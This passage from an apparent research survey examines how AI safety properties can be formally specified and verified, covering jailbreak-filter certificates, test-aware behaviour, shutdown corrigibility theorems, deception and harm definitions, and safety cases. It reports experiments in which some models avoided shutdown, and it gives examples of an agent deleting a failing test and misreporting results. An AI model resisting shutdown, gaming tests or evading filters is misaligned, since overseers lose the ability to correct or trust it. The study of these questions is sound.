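Prohibitions also don't specify what an agent must do. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it cannot naturally express the rule that an agent must resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole program for such duties before it runs. But in the paper's tests on AgentDojo, 22 of 97 programs passed both systems' checks and still did not do what the user had asked.

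The system in *Progent* (2025) helps people maintain the rules by checking mathematically whether a policy change would widen an agent's permissions. Deciding which permissions match a request is harder, and Bensalem and colleagues list translating informal intent into checkable rules as an open problem.

### Outputs that a classifier forbids

No list of tool calls defines a harmful answer. A common substitute is a reference classifier, a program c that scores any text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The specification is then

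c(y) < 0.5 for every output y that the user receives.

This is easy to prove. A few lines of code can calculate the score and replace any output that reaches 0.5 with a fixed refusal that scores lower. The theorem then holds for every prompt and every language model, however dangerous, so whether it ensures safe outputs depends entirely on c.

A specification can require that a classifier's harm score for each output be below a fixed threshold. This requirement is exact, and a program can check it before anyone sees the output. But a low score indicates a harmless output only if the classifier agrees with human judgement on the outputs that occur in use, and the evidence for that agreement comes from a test set. Any guarantee that outputs are harmless therefore assumes that the agreement measured on the test set also holds in deployment, where the distribution is unknown.

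Optimisation makes the problem worse. If the classifier misses one harmful text in 1,000, an attacker who gets 1,000 versions of a harmful answer has a 63% chance that at least one passes, assuming each version independently has the same 0.1% chance. A user can also split a dangerous request into ten questions whose answers all look harmless. The specification also doesn't require the system to be useful, so a system that refuses everything satisfies it.

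Certified defences address a narrower problem, in which an attacker adds text to a harmful prompt to get it past a filter. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues describe a method called erase-and-check. It removes the last token from the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to d tokens, and runs the filter on every version. If the filter flags any of them, the system rejects the prompt. When an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a prompt P, one of the shortened versions is P itself. The certificate therefore covers

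all prompts P + s, where the filter flags P and s has at most d tokens.

With d = 20 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the certificate covers about 10^90 prompts for each P. It does not cover many simple attacks, such as paraphrasing P, translating it or adding 21 tokens, and these may get through. If the filter does not recognise P itself as harmful, the certificate covers no version of it. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the certificate covered 92% of harmful prompts against endings of up to 20 tokens, and 94% of safe prompts still got through. The filter blocks a safe prompt when a shortened version looks dangerous, as when "How do I kill a frozen program?" becomes "How do I kill a".

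The method can also cover tokens scattered through the prompt, but the number of versions the filter must check grows quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens with up to 20 insertions, it would be more than 10^20.

SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), randomly changes several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that the attack stops working once a certain number of characters change. This is often true of the meaningless strings that automated attacks produce, but we have little reason to expect it of a persuasive story in plain English.

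### Equal treatment of groups

Formal definitions of fairness are easy to write, but they conflict with each other. Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants it expects to default. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and 500 in A and 200 in B would default. The bank refuses 80% of those who would default in each group. The table shows two policies for group B.

| | Group A | Group B, refusals equally reliable | Group B, equal risk of wrongful refusal |
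|---|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of reliable borrowers refused | 20% | 5% | 20% |

If refusals are correct equally often in both groups, a reliable borrower in A is four times as likely to be refused as one in B. If that risk is made equal, half of the refusals in B are mistakes.

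Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the conflict is unavoidable. Let p be the share of a group who would default, v the share of refusals that are correct, and t the share of defaulters whom the bank refuses. Then

share of reliable borrowers refused = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.

If v and t are the same for both groups and p differs, the left side must differ too, unless the bank never refuses a reliable borrower or never catches a defaulter. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for three conditions on risk scores. The first is that a score means the same in each group, so that 30% of people with a score of 30% default. The second is that future defaulters have the same average score in each group, and the third is that people who repay do too. All three conditions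 can hold only if the groups have equal default rates or the predictions are perfect.

Refusing an equal share of each group also conflicts with accuracy. If the bank refuses 350 people in each group, at least 150 of the people refused in B would have repaid, and at least 150 people in A who will default get loans.

A proof can therefore show that a system meets one of these definitions, but not which definition people should want. Each definition is exact, but the facts needed to check it are hard to observe because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A violation shows only after many decisions, so a monitor can't block it at any single decision. The guarantee also depends on the deployment distribution, since the rates change when different people apply.

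The table also shows how optimisation can go wrong. Moving from the first policy for group B to the second equalises the risk of wrongful refusal by refusing another 120 reliable borrowers in B, while nobody in A benefits.

The bank could instead require that changing only an applicant's recorded group never changes the decision. A tester can check this by running the program twice, without knowing who would repay. But a program that meets this requirement can still use postcodes or first names to much the same effect.

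### The same behaviour in tests and in use

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in use as it did in the tests. One can write this as non-interference between two runs:

M(x, test) and M(x, deployed) have the same distribution of outputs, for every task x.

M is the model, and its second input is a signal showing which setting it is in. The condition is a hyperproperty, so no single run can violate it. If the signal were a separate variable, an interpreter like LLMbda's could label it and keep it from affecting anything the model does.

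In practice, the model receives one piece of text, t = g(x, s), where g combines the task x with the setting s. Clues about s can be anywhere in t. A test may have invented company names, a suspiciously tidy inbox or an old date, and no program can find and remove every such clue. The property holds automatically if the texts for the two settings are identical, but otherwise somebody has to decide which differences belong to the setting and which to the task.

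The same clue can indicate both a difference that should change a model's behavior and one that should not. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed, the models had permission to attack practice machines but not real companies. People wanted the models to treat real machines differently from practice ones, whether or not anyone was watching. But a clue that a machine is fake is usually also a clue that the model is in a test.

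Models may already react to clues that they are being tested. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks and became cautious. If so, the test understates how useful the model would be in ordinary work. Tests would also overstate the safety of a model that is careful only when it is being tested.

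A narrower specification could list pairs of texts that differ only in a date or a web address and require the same behaviour on both. Its terms would be exact, but it would cover Hilton's example of a model that changes its behaviour in 2032 only if the list included that year. Training a model to meet the specification could also teach it to rely on clues that are not on the list. The specification also does not require good behaviour, so a model that is equally harmful on both texts in each pair would satisfy it.

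A violation is hard to observe because a real conversation happens only once. A tester can replay it with altered clues, but the replay may contain new signs of a test. Because outputs vary by chance, detecting a small difference takes many replays, and by then the original output has had its effect.

A company can also remove the signal by choosing sessions for review at random after the model has finished its work. The model's behaviour cannot depend on a choice that nobody has made yet, so the reviewed sessions are a fair sample of its behaviour in use during that period, and this requires no proof about the model. But any harm in those sessions has already happened, so this method is unsuitable for finding out whether a model would do something catastrophic.

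## Specifying honesty, acceptance of shutdown, harm and intended goals

Engineers can specify permissions and data flows in terms of events inside a computer. Whether a system is honest, accepts shutdown or does harm also depends on why it acts, what people believe and what would have happened otherwise. Researchers have formally defined all three properties, but each definition needs a model that supplies these facts.

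### Acceptance of shutdown

Part of acceptance of shutdown is easy to specify. A programmer can prove that an operating system ends an agent's process within a second of a stop signal, although this does not stop copies the agent has started on other machines. The property becomes hard to specify when the agent can influence whether anyone sends the signal.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets five requirements for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent must shut down when someone presses the button, must not try to prevent a press, and must not try to cause one. Any agents it builds must obey the button too. Otherwise, the agent should pursue its normal goal.

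They studied agents that maximise utility, a number for how good each outcome is. The agent takes an action a, learns whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. Let N be the utility for its normal goal and S the utility for shutting down. If the agent simply receives N without a press and S with one, it has a reason to prevent a press whenever it expects N to be higher, and to cause one whenever it expects S to be higher. A method called utility indifference corrects this by adding a term to S:

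f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a].

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that it shuts down after a press and won't accept a lower E[N | not pressed, a] just to change the probability of a press.

However, the agent now chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button. Suppose it gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the formula gives 10 and the agent builds the arm. The agent also has no reason to make the machines it builds obey the button, and would leave that feature out if including it reduced its utility even slightly.

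Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems about how general the difficulty is. The first is about an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. The proof requires six conditions, including that the agent plans at least one step ahead, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), and that it does not care whether it tampered with the button if everything else is the same.

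The second theorem concerns how often an agent has such a preference. It assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or a long run, and prefers discovering more facts when runs are the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so it has a reason to influence the button in at least 30.

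The third theorem says that more patient agents would give up more to prevent a shutdown. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts in the second step than 50 in the first, and gains nothing from an extra step without discoveries. It would then give up the 50 facts to prevent a shutdown at the second step.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results do not show that dangerous agents would resist shutdown. An agent's preferences may depend on whether someone has asked it to stop, just as a dog that would rather eat something may drop it when asked. An agent could also care about people enough to accept shutdown before a catastrophe. Thornley considers training agents to avoid tampering but doubts that anyone could confirm that the training had worked. The agent might learn not to block access to the shutdown button but still use misleading arguments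 or build a decoy button. Thorstad may be right that the danger is unproven, but someone who needs a guarantee still has to address Thornley's doubt about confirming the result of training.

Whether language models resist shutdown in tests depends so much on the wording of their instructions that the results don't support a general tendency to resist or a general willingness to comply. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to shut themselves down.

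One way around the theorems is to give up completeness. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length and choose at random between runs of different lengths. Together with other conditions, this implies that the agent acts as if it could not change the probability of shutdown at any moment. This definition is easier than most to apply to a trained network, because a tester can offer choices and count the answers. Thornley and others have trained simple agents this way. But the tests cover only the choices offered, and the agent would still disable the shutdown button as a side effect of something that helped with its task.

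### A proof of corrigibility and its conditions

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five separate scores, for waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and being useful. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights that keep usefulness from outweighing safety. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best policy always waits for approval, tells the truth and keeps the off switch working.

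A trained network would only approximate these scores. For this case, the single-round theorem gives

probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × scoring error),

where C depends on the weights. The paper's abstract refers to a mean-squared error, which a developer could estimate from test data. The theorem itself uses the largest scoring error over every possible history. Suppose the truth score mistakes a lie for the truth in just one history, however rare. The scoring error is then at least twice that score's weight, which makes the bound greater than 4. No probability exceeds 1, so the guarantee is vacuous.

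Nayebi suggests measuring truthfulness with question sets such as TruthfulQA, and obedience by how likely the model is to produce a stop token. Those are sensible tests, but no finite set of questions can establish a maximum over all histories.

The theorem for several rounds has an even stricter condition. Let W be the largest total score possible in one round, and let γ be how much the agent values the next round compared with this one. Each of three safety margins must exceed

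2Wγ / (1 − γ).

One of these margins is at most the weight of the fourth score, which is less than a quarter of W, so γ must be below 1/9. The proof therefore covers only agents that care very little about the future, while Thornley's third theorem suggests that patient agents will sacrifice the most to influence the button.

The same theorem guarantees that people benefit overall if the agent's worst-case usefulness is at least B. But B is the highest usefulness a round can have, so the worst case would have to equal the best. Even then, the formula allows no error. The single-round result avoids both problems, but it requires exact scores.

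Holtman (2019) proves in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* that a safety layer keeps an agent correctable in a large set of "non-hostile universes". A hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer, so anyone relying on the theorem has to show that the deployment contains no such forces.

### Deception

Nayebi's truth score requires every statement to be true. An agent can satisfy this by saying nothing, or by deleting the one test that failed and then reporting that all 40 tests passed.

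Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a better definition in 2023, in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They express this in a structural causal game, a diagram of which variables influence which, including each party's decisions and goals. They define belief and intention by behaviour, so the definition does not require knowing anyone's thoughts. Roughly, an agent believes a statement if it acts as it would after learning that the statement is true.

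*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) explains intention with a similar comparison. An agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make it content with a different policy. In the paper's example, one side in a conflict is usually strong but sometimes weak, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. Its opponent sees the choice and attacks only after a retreat. The first side's best policy is always to defend, so that it appears strong even when weak. If the opponent were certain never to attack, the first side would choose the honest policy and retreat when weak. It therefore defends to prevent an attack, and its bluff counts as deception.

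The main theorem by Ward and colleagues gives conditions the diagram must meet for deception to be possible. For example, the other party's decision must affect something the deceiver is trying to achieve. If engineers can prove that it has no such effect, they can rule out deception without examining every message.

To apply this to a chatbot, a tester has to find out how the model would act if it had different information, which changing the prompt can partly show. The tester also needs to know what the user believes and which honest policy to use for comparison, and a log of the conversation contains neither.

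The definition can also miss misleading behaviour. Suppose training has rewarded a model for answers that users rate highly, and users like reassuring answers. The model wrongly tells a user that a worrying symptom is harmless. If the rating depends on the answer's tone, and the model would say the same thing whatever the user came to believe, then the user's false belief is only a side effect and the definition does not count the answer as deception. The user is still as misinformed as if the model had deceived them.

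A much narrower rule, usable today, requires an agent's report to list every test in the log with its recorded result. A program can check this against the log before anyone reads the report. The rule makes the report accurate, but it doesn't ensure good work, because the agent could still choose easy tests.

### Harm

In *Counterfactual harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action. In simplified form,

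harm = E[max(0, utility under the default − utility under the action)].

Taking the maximum inside the average keeps benefits to some people from cancelling harm to others. Suppose 40% of patients would survive an illness without treatment. Drug A saves half of the rest and has no other effect, so 70% survive. Drug B also has a 70% survival rate, but it cures 70% of patients and kills the other 30% regardless of who would have survived without it. With no treatment as the default, 12% of all patients would have lived but are killed by B (0.4 × 0.3), while A kills no one.

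A trial that records survival cannot distinguish these drugs, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment. Given only the 40% and 70% figures, a drug could be killing anywhere from 0 to 30% of patients. Narrowing that range takes a causal model of how the drug works. Richens and colleagues also prove that algorithms which ignore what would have happened otherwise will choose needlessly harmful actions after some changes of distribution. The definition is therefore valuable for deployments that differ from training, but applying it requires knowledge that ordinary performance data do not provide.

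The result also depends on the default. A medical assistant that notices a dangerous combination of drugs and says nothing does no harm if the default is inaction, but a great deal if the default is a competent doctor's advice. An assistant optimised to avoid harm relative to inaction could stop giving warnings.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility instead of a default action, and ask whether the action actually caused an outcome below that level. Richens and colleagues object using the case of a drowning soldier. If the default is the utility of a dead soldier, shooting him does not count as harm. With a higher default, merely failing to rescue him can count as harm. The definition can likewise imply that Alice harmed Bob by not giving him her golf clubs.

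Both definitions can work where people agree on the default and understand the causes, as they may when choosing the dose of a well-studied drug. Applying them to a chatbot would require modelling what each user would otherwise have read, believed and done.

### Intended goals in natural language

Nobody has a formula for everything people want from an AI system. OpenAI therefore publishes the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes Claude's Constitution, long documents in ordinary language that describe how their models should behave. Developers use such documents in training and evaluation. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, explain that translating them into a formal language loses meaning because they rely on defaults, exceptions and the differences between "may", "should" and "must", which formal languages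 tend not to preserve.

Ordinary language keeps these distinctions but leaves room for interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how much. The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and used language models to write requests that set two values against each other. One request asked for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters without any moral lesson. The researchers then scored the responses of 12 leading models from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

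In over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly. In over 70,000, most of the models diverged substantially. Models would disagree less often in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to force a conflict. The models also came from four companies with different aims, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean any document is flawed.

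Comparing five OpenAI models with OpenAI's own document is more informative. All five failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where OpenAI's models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these failures to conflicting principles. For example, "assume best intentions" supports answering a risky question that may have a legitimate purpose, while safety rules support refusing.

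The three language models that judged 5,000 responses also disagreed, with each pair reaching the same verdict on 67.5% to 76.8% of them. When a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because the omissions made it inaccurate. A proof that one judge would approve every response would be weak evidence that another judge, or a person, would approve them.

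Newer work finds similar problems by different methods. Xie and colleagues examined the text of OpenAI's document instead of the models' behaviour. They split it into 405 rules and looked for pairs of equal authority where

some situation triggers both rules, and no response satisfies both.

A language model reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five. In one, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires the code to run. No response can follow both rules, so no model can be proven to follow the whole document in this situation.

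Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including both companies' specifications and several financial regulations. A panel of language models judged that only 489 of them were obligations that an AI system could keep or break in a single response or tool call. Rhodes and Singer then measured how well eight models complied. Using a different judge changed a model's score by as much as 0.22 on a 0-to-1 scale but did not change the models' ranking. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for showing that a model meets a fixed standard, as a guarantee would require.

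Adding examples could make the documents more precise. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests collecting human decisions on varied cases, much as courts clarify a law by applying it. This should narrow the disagreement, but somebody still has to judge which past case a new one resembles. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) cites a finding that different models applying the same set of principles agree only 73% of the time. A specification in ordinary language therefore has to include its interpreter, and a strongly optimised system may learn to exploit the interpreter's mistakes.

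### Whether alignment is undecidable

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

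*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the standard proof. Nayebi uses the same idea for unsafe actions:

1. Take any program P.
2. Build an agent that runs P and does nothing else unless P finishes, in which case it takes a forbidden action.
3. The agent is unsafe exactly when P finishes.

A procedure that correctly classified every agent would therefore determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

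The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but it still allows a proof about a particular program designed to be provable. The output filter in the previous section is an example, because its guarantee holds for every language model. A verifier can also answer "unknown" for programs it cannot handle, and a company can decline to deploy those. Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should guarantee alignment through a system's architecture instead of checking arbitrary models afterwards. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, goes further and finds that Rice's theorem cannot, in general, settle whether an arbitrary machine's traits, such as being moral, are decidable.

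Many questions about a language model are decidable anyway, because the number of possible prompts is finite. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens per prompt, there are about 10^5,000 full-length prompts. A computer could in principle try them all, so the obstacle is the amount of computation. This argument may not apply to an agent with unlimited external memory, but its developers can limit how many steps it takes. Nayebi states that a randomised procedure can then check safety efficiently. That seems optimistic, because if an agent misbehaves only after a particular long password, random runs would almost certainly miss the misbehaviour.

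Even an unlimited computer would need an exact property to check. For "does what people intend", nobody has one.

### The properties compared

The table applies the previous section's five tests of a usable specification. "With a trusted model" means that the definition is exact, but a proof also needs a justifiable model of people or their surroundings. Such models may exist for a small game or a well-studied drug, but not yet for open conversation.

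| Property | Formal terms | Observable facts | Timely violations | Few assumptions | Strong optimisation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stop signal ends the agent's process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: copies elsewhere keep running | Usable now |
| A report matches the log | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: the agent can choose easy tests | Usable now |
| The agent does not influence the shutdown button | Within a model | Partly | Partly | No | No: the agent may find methods that the model leaves out | Usable with a trusted model |
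| The agent does not deceive | Within a model | No: people's beliefs are hidden | Rarely | No | Partly: it can mislead as a side effect | Usable with a trusted model |
| The agent does no counterfactual harm | Within a model | No: nobody sees the alternative outcome | Rarely | No | Partly: it can withhold help | Usable with a trusted model |
| The model follows a natural-language document | No | Partly | Partly | No | No: it can exploit the judge's mistakes | No usable specification |
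| The system pursues the goals people intend | No | No | No | No | No | No usable specification |

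## Stating a guarantee together with the doubt about its assumptions

A theorem limits the failure rate only while its assumptions hold, but whoever approves a deployment accepts the risk whether they hold or not. Let p be the proved limit on the probability of failure when the assumptions hold, and x the probability that at least one of them is false. Then

probability of failure ≤ p × (1 − x) + 1 × x ≤ p + x.

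The 1 stands for the worst case, in which the system is certain to fail if an assumption is false. With a proved failure rate of one in a million and a 2% doubt about the assumptions, the total is 2.0001%. Proving a failure rate of zero (p = 0) would lower the total to 2%, while halving the doubt would lower it to about 1%. An alarm with a working fallback makes a false assumption less likely to cause a failure. If the fallback prevents nine in ten of these failures and the doubt is still 2%, the total falls to about 0.2%.

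*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the same reasoning to reports that put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is. The total chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Ord and colleagues argue that a flaw is more likely to mean the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher than one in a billion. The same applies to a proved failure rate close to zero.

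They suggest using past error rates to estimate the doubt. In hospitals, for example, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error, even though staff try hard to avoid them. For verified software, 2% may be optimistic, since all three research systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had bugs that the proofs had not ruled out.

A doubt of 2% can describe two different situations. If a proof about a car assumes a dry road and 2% of trips are wet, the theorem fails to cover about 20 trips in every 1,000. If there is a 2% chance that the engineers modelled the brakes wrongly, the theorem probably covers every trip but may cover none. The two doubts carry the same risk on a single trip but different risks over many trips. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) warns against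 calculating long-term survival from the single-use figure. Over 1,000 trips, that calculation gives 0.98^1000, or about two chances in a billion of no failure. If the doubt is about the brake model, the chance of no failure is at least 97.9%.

### What failure-free tests support

Even without a proof, testing gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is q, then n independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, so n tests without a failure support a limit of about 3/n at 95% confidence. For example, supporting a limit of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 tests without a failure.

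This calculation also depends on assumptions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) lists those in IEC 61508, an international safety standard: the tests must have the same distribution as real use, they must be independent, and somebody must notice every failure. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) calculates limits that allow for doubt about the independence of the tests.

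Bishop and Povyakalo also calculate the effect of a change in the distribution. In their example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, but only six of those tests come from the rarest class. Six successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in that class. This hardly matters while the class makes up 0.2% of inputs, but if its share rises to 10.2%, the upper limit on the whole system's failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.04. Another 300 tests of that class would have kept the limit to 0.0022.

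Tests can also expose a proof's false assumptions, because they run the real program on a real machine. Even a short series of tests is valuable. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system's failure rate is at most 0.0005. Before any tests, the bound above gives a failure probability of 0.0105, nearly all of it from the 1% doubt. Bishop and colleagues show that 50 tests without a failure lower this to 0.00057, because a system that fails on most inputs would almost certainly have failed by then.

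Further tests cannot bring the figure below 0.0005 unless the expert also thinks the system may never fail. If the expert is 90% confident that it never will, 100 successful tests lower the figure to 0.00008. A proof of a simple program can justify such confidence, but testing alone gives little reason for it.

### Backing up a proved component

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) studies systems with two channels, either of which can prevent a failure. Its starting point was Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where a program of about 100,000 lines and a much simpler hardwired system can each shut down the reactor.

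For two ordinary channels, multiplying the failure rates gives too low a figure. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, both will usually fail together more often than once in a million, because a situation that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. The calculation is different if one channel is "possibly perfect", meaning that it may be free of any fault that could cause a critical failure. Let a be the failure rate of the tested channel and b the probability that the proved channel is imperfect. In the worst case, an imperfect channel fails whenever the tested one does, so

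probability that both fail ≤ a × b.

With a = 10^−3 and b = 10^−2, the limit is 10^−5, or one in 100,000.

Multiplying is valid here because the proved channel is either perfect or not before any demand arrives. Once a and b are known, a failure of the tested channel on one demand therefore gives no information about whether the proved channel is perfect. In practice, people have to estimate a and b, and these estimates must be independent as well. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that a is 0.002 and b is 0.02, or that both are 0. The averages are still 0.001 and 0.01, but the average of a × b is 2 × 10^−5, twice the product of the averages.

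Such dependence can come from a shared misunderstanding, as when both teams work from the same wrong requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability C for faults common to both channels:

probability of failure ≤ C + a × b.

They suggest 10^−5 for C, which raises the total to 2 × 10^−5. Improving a and b to 10^−4 each would lower their product to 10^−8, but the total would still be slightly above 10^−5.

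Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines in February 2005 on a flight from Hong Kong to London. The tanks feeding those engines were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps could not send its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel, but the warning system ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby attribute both problems to the same mistaken idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy.

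The rate a is also an average over the demands in normal use. If an attacker sends only inputs on which the tested channel fails, a becomes 1 and the limit rises to 1%, the full doubt about the proved channel.

### Recording assumptions in a safety case

A decision-maker also needs to know where a doubt of 2% comes from. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces safety cases to Britain in the 1970s, when a government committee found that fixed safety rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking.

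The writer of a safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each. A proof can support one of these claims, but its assumptions become further claims that need their own evidence. In the Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*), the writer records such conditions as "sideclaims" beside the step that depends on them. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt part of the argument. The main claim counts as unsupported until somebody has refuted each defeater or accepted it as a minor remaining doubt.

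*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the claim that releasing an advanced AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Part of the argument is that the company can take the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. One defeater is that past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks. Another is that managers may ignore the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the model running.

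An earlier framework, *Safety Cases* by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), has developers justify their assumptions about the deployment before they analyse the model's behaviour. One such assumption is that nobody can steal the model's weights. Clymer and colleagues also recommend that regulators review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous.

A safety case for an AI system can go out of date quickly. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that an outside supplier may change the model without notice. If the weights change, a theorem about the old ones no longer covers the system in use, so the safety case should name the exact model version. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*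 (2026) proposes updating the confidence in a safety argument while the system runs.

### Whether confidence can be a number

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the confidence in their argument about taking the model offline. The argument has seven parts that must all be true, so an overall confidence of 95% requires about 99.3% in each. They doubt anyone can justify such high figures for a new technology, and a complete safety case has many more parts. The calculation also gives more thorough arguments a lower overall confidence, because every added claim with any doubt reduces it.

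Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, are more sceptical. They reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that the only evidence for most of them was a worked example. For nine of the methods, they found a case that gave an implausible result, often by slightly changing the original example. They conclude that these methods need more validation before anyone uses them to approve a critical system.

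Bloomfield and Rushby reply that words can mislead too, as when officials disagreed before the Bay of Pigs invasion about what a "fair chance" of success meant. They accept that numbers can also do harm, as before the Challenger disaster, when managers relied on calculated risks despite the engineers' concerns about the seals. They no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts as a general method, because the results are very low and hardly depend on the structure of the argument. Their new method accounts for how the claims are related, so a second kind of evidence for the same claim can raise confidence. They argue that it avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but they still treat the result as a subjective judgement that comes after checking the logic.

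Adding the doubts about a single proof's assumptions still gives a valid upper bound on the probability that at least one is false. The critics are right that a doubt of 2% is not a measurement, but many decisions need only a rough figure. If the proved rate is one in a million, either a 0.1% or a 10% doubt is reason to work on the assumptions rather than the proof. But the figure is too rough for a decision that depends on whether the doubt is 1% or 2%.

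### A one-page statement

Barrett and colleagues advise giving executives the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people accept more risk when they read that something is "90% safe". The statement below follows that advice for an invented insurance company that wants to delete old electronic documents automatically but must keep any that a court case needs. Either of two checks can stop a deletion. One is a small program, with a proof, that looks up the document's claim number in a register of court cases. The other is a language model that reads the document.

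| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| System | Document sorter, version 3.1, which marks each document "keep" or "delete" |
| Failure | The sorter deletes a document that a court case needs |
| Theorem | For every document and every state of the register, the program blocks deletion if the document's claim number is in the register |
| What the theorem allows | Deleting a needed document whose case is not in the register; keeping every document forever |
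| Assumptions, with the doubt about each | The upload site always attaches the right claim number (1%). The register lists every case before its documents are due for deletion (0.6%). The compiler, server and database behave as the proof assumes (0.4%). |
| Doubt about the proved check | At most 2% in total |
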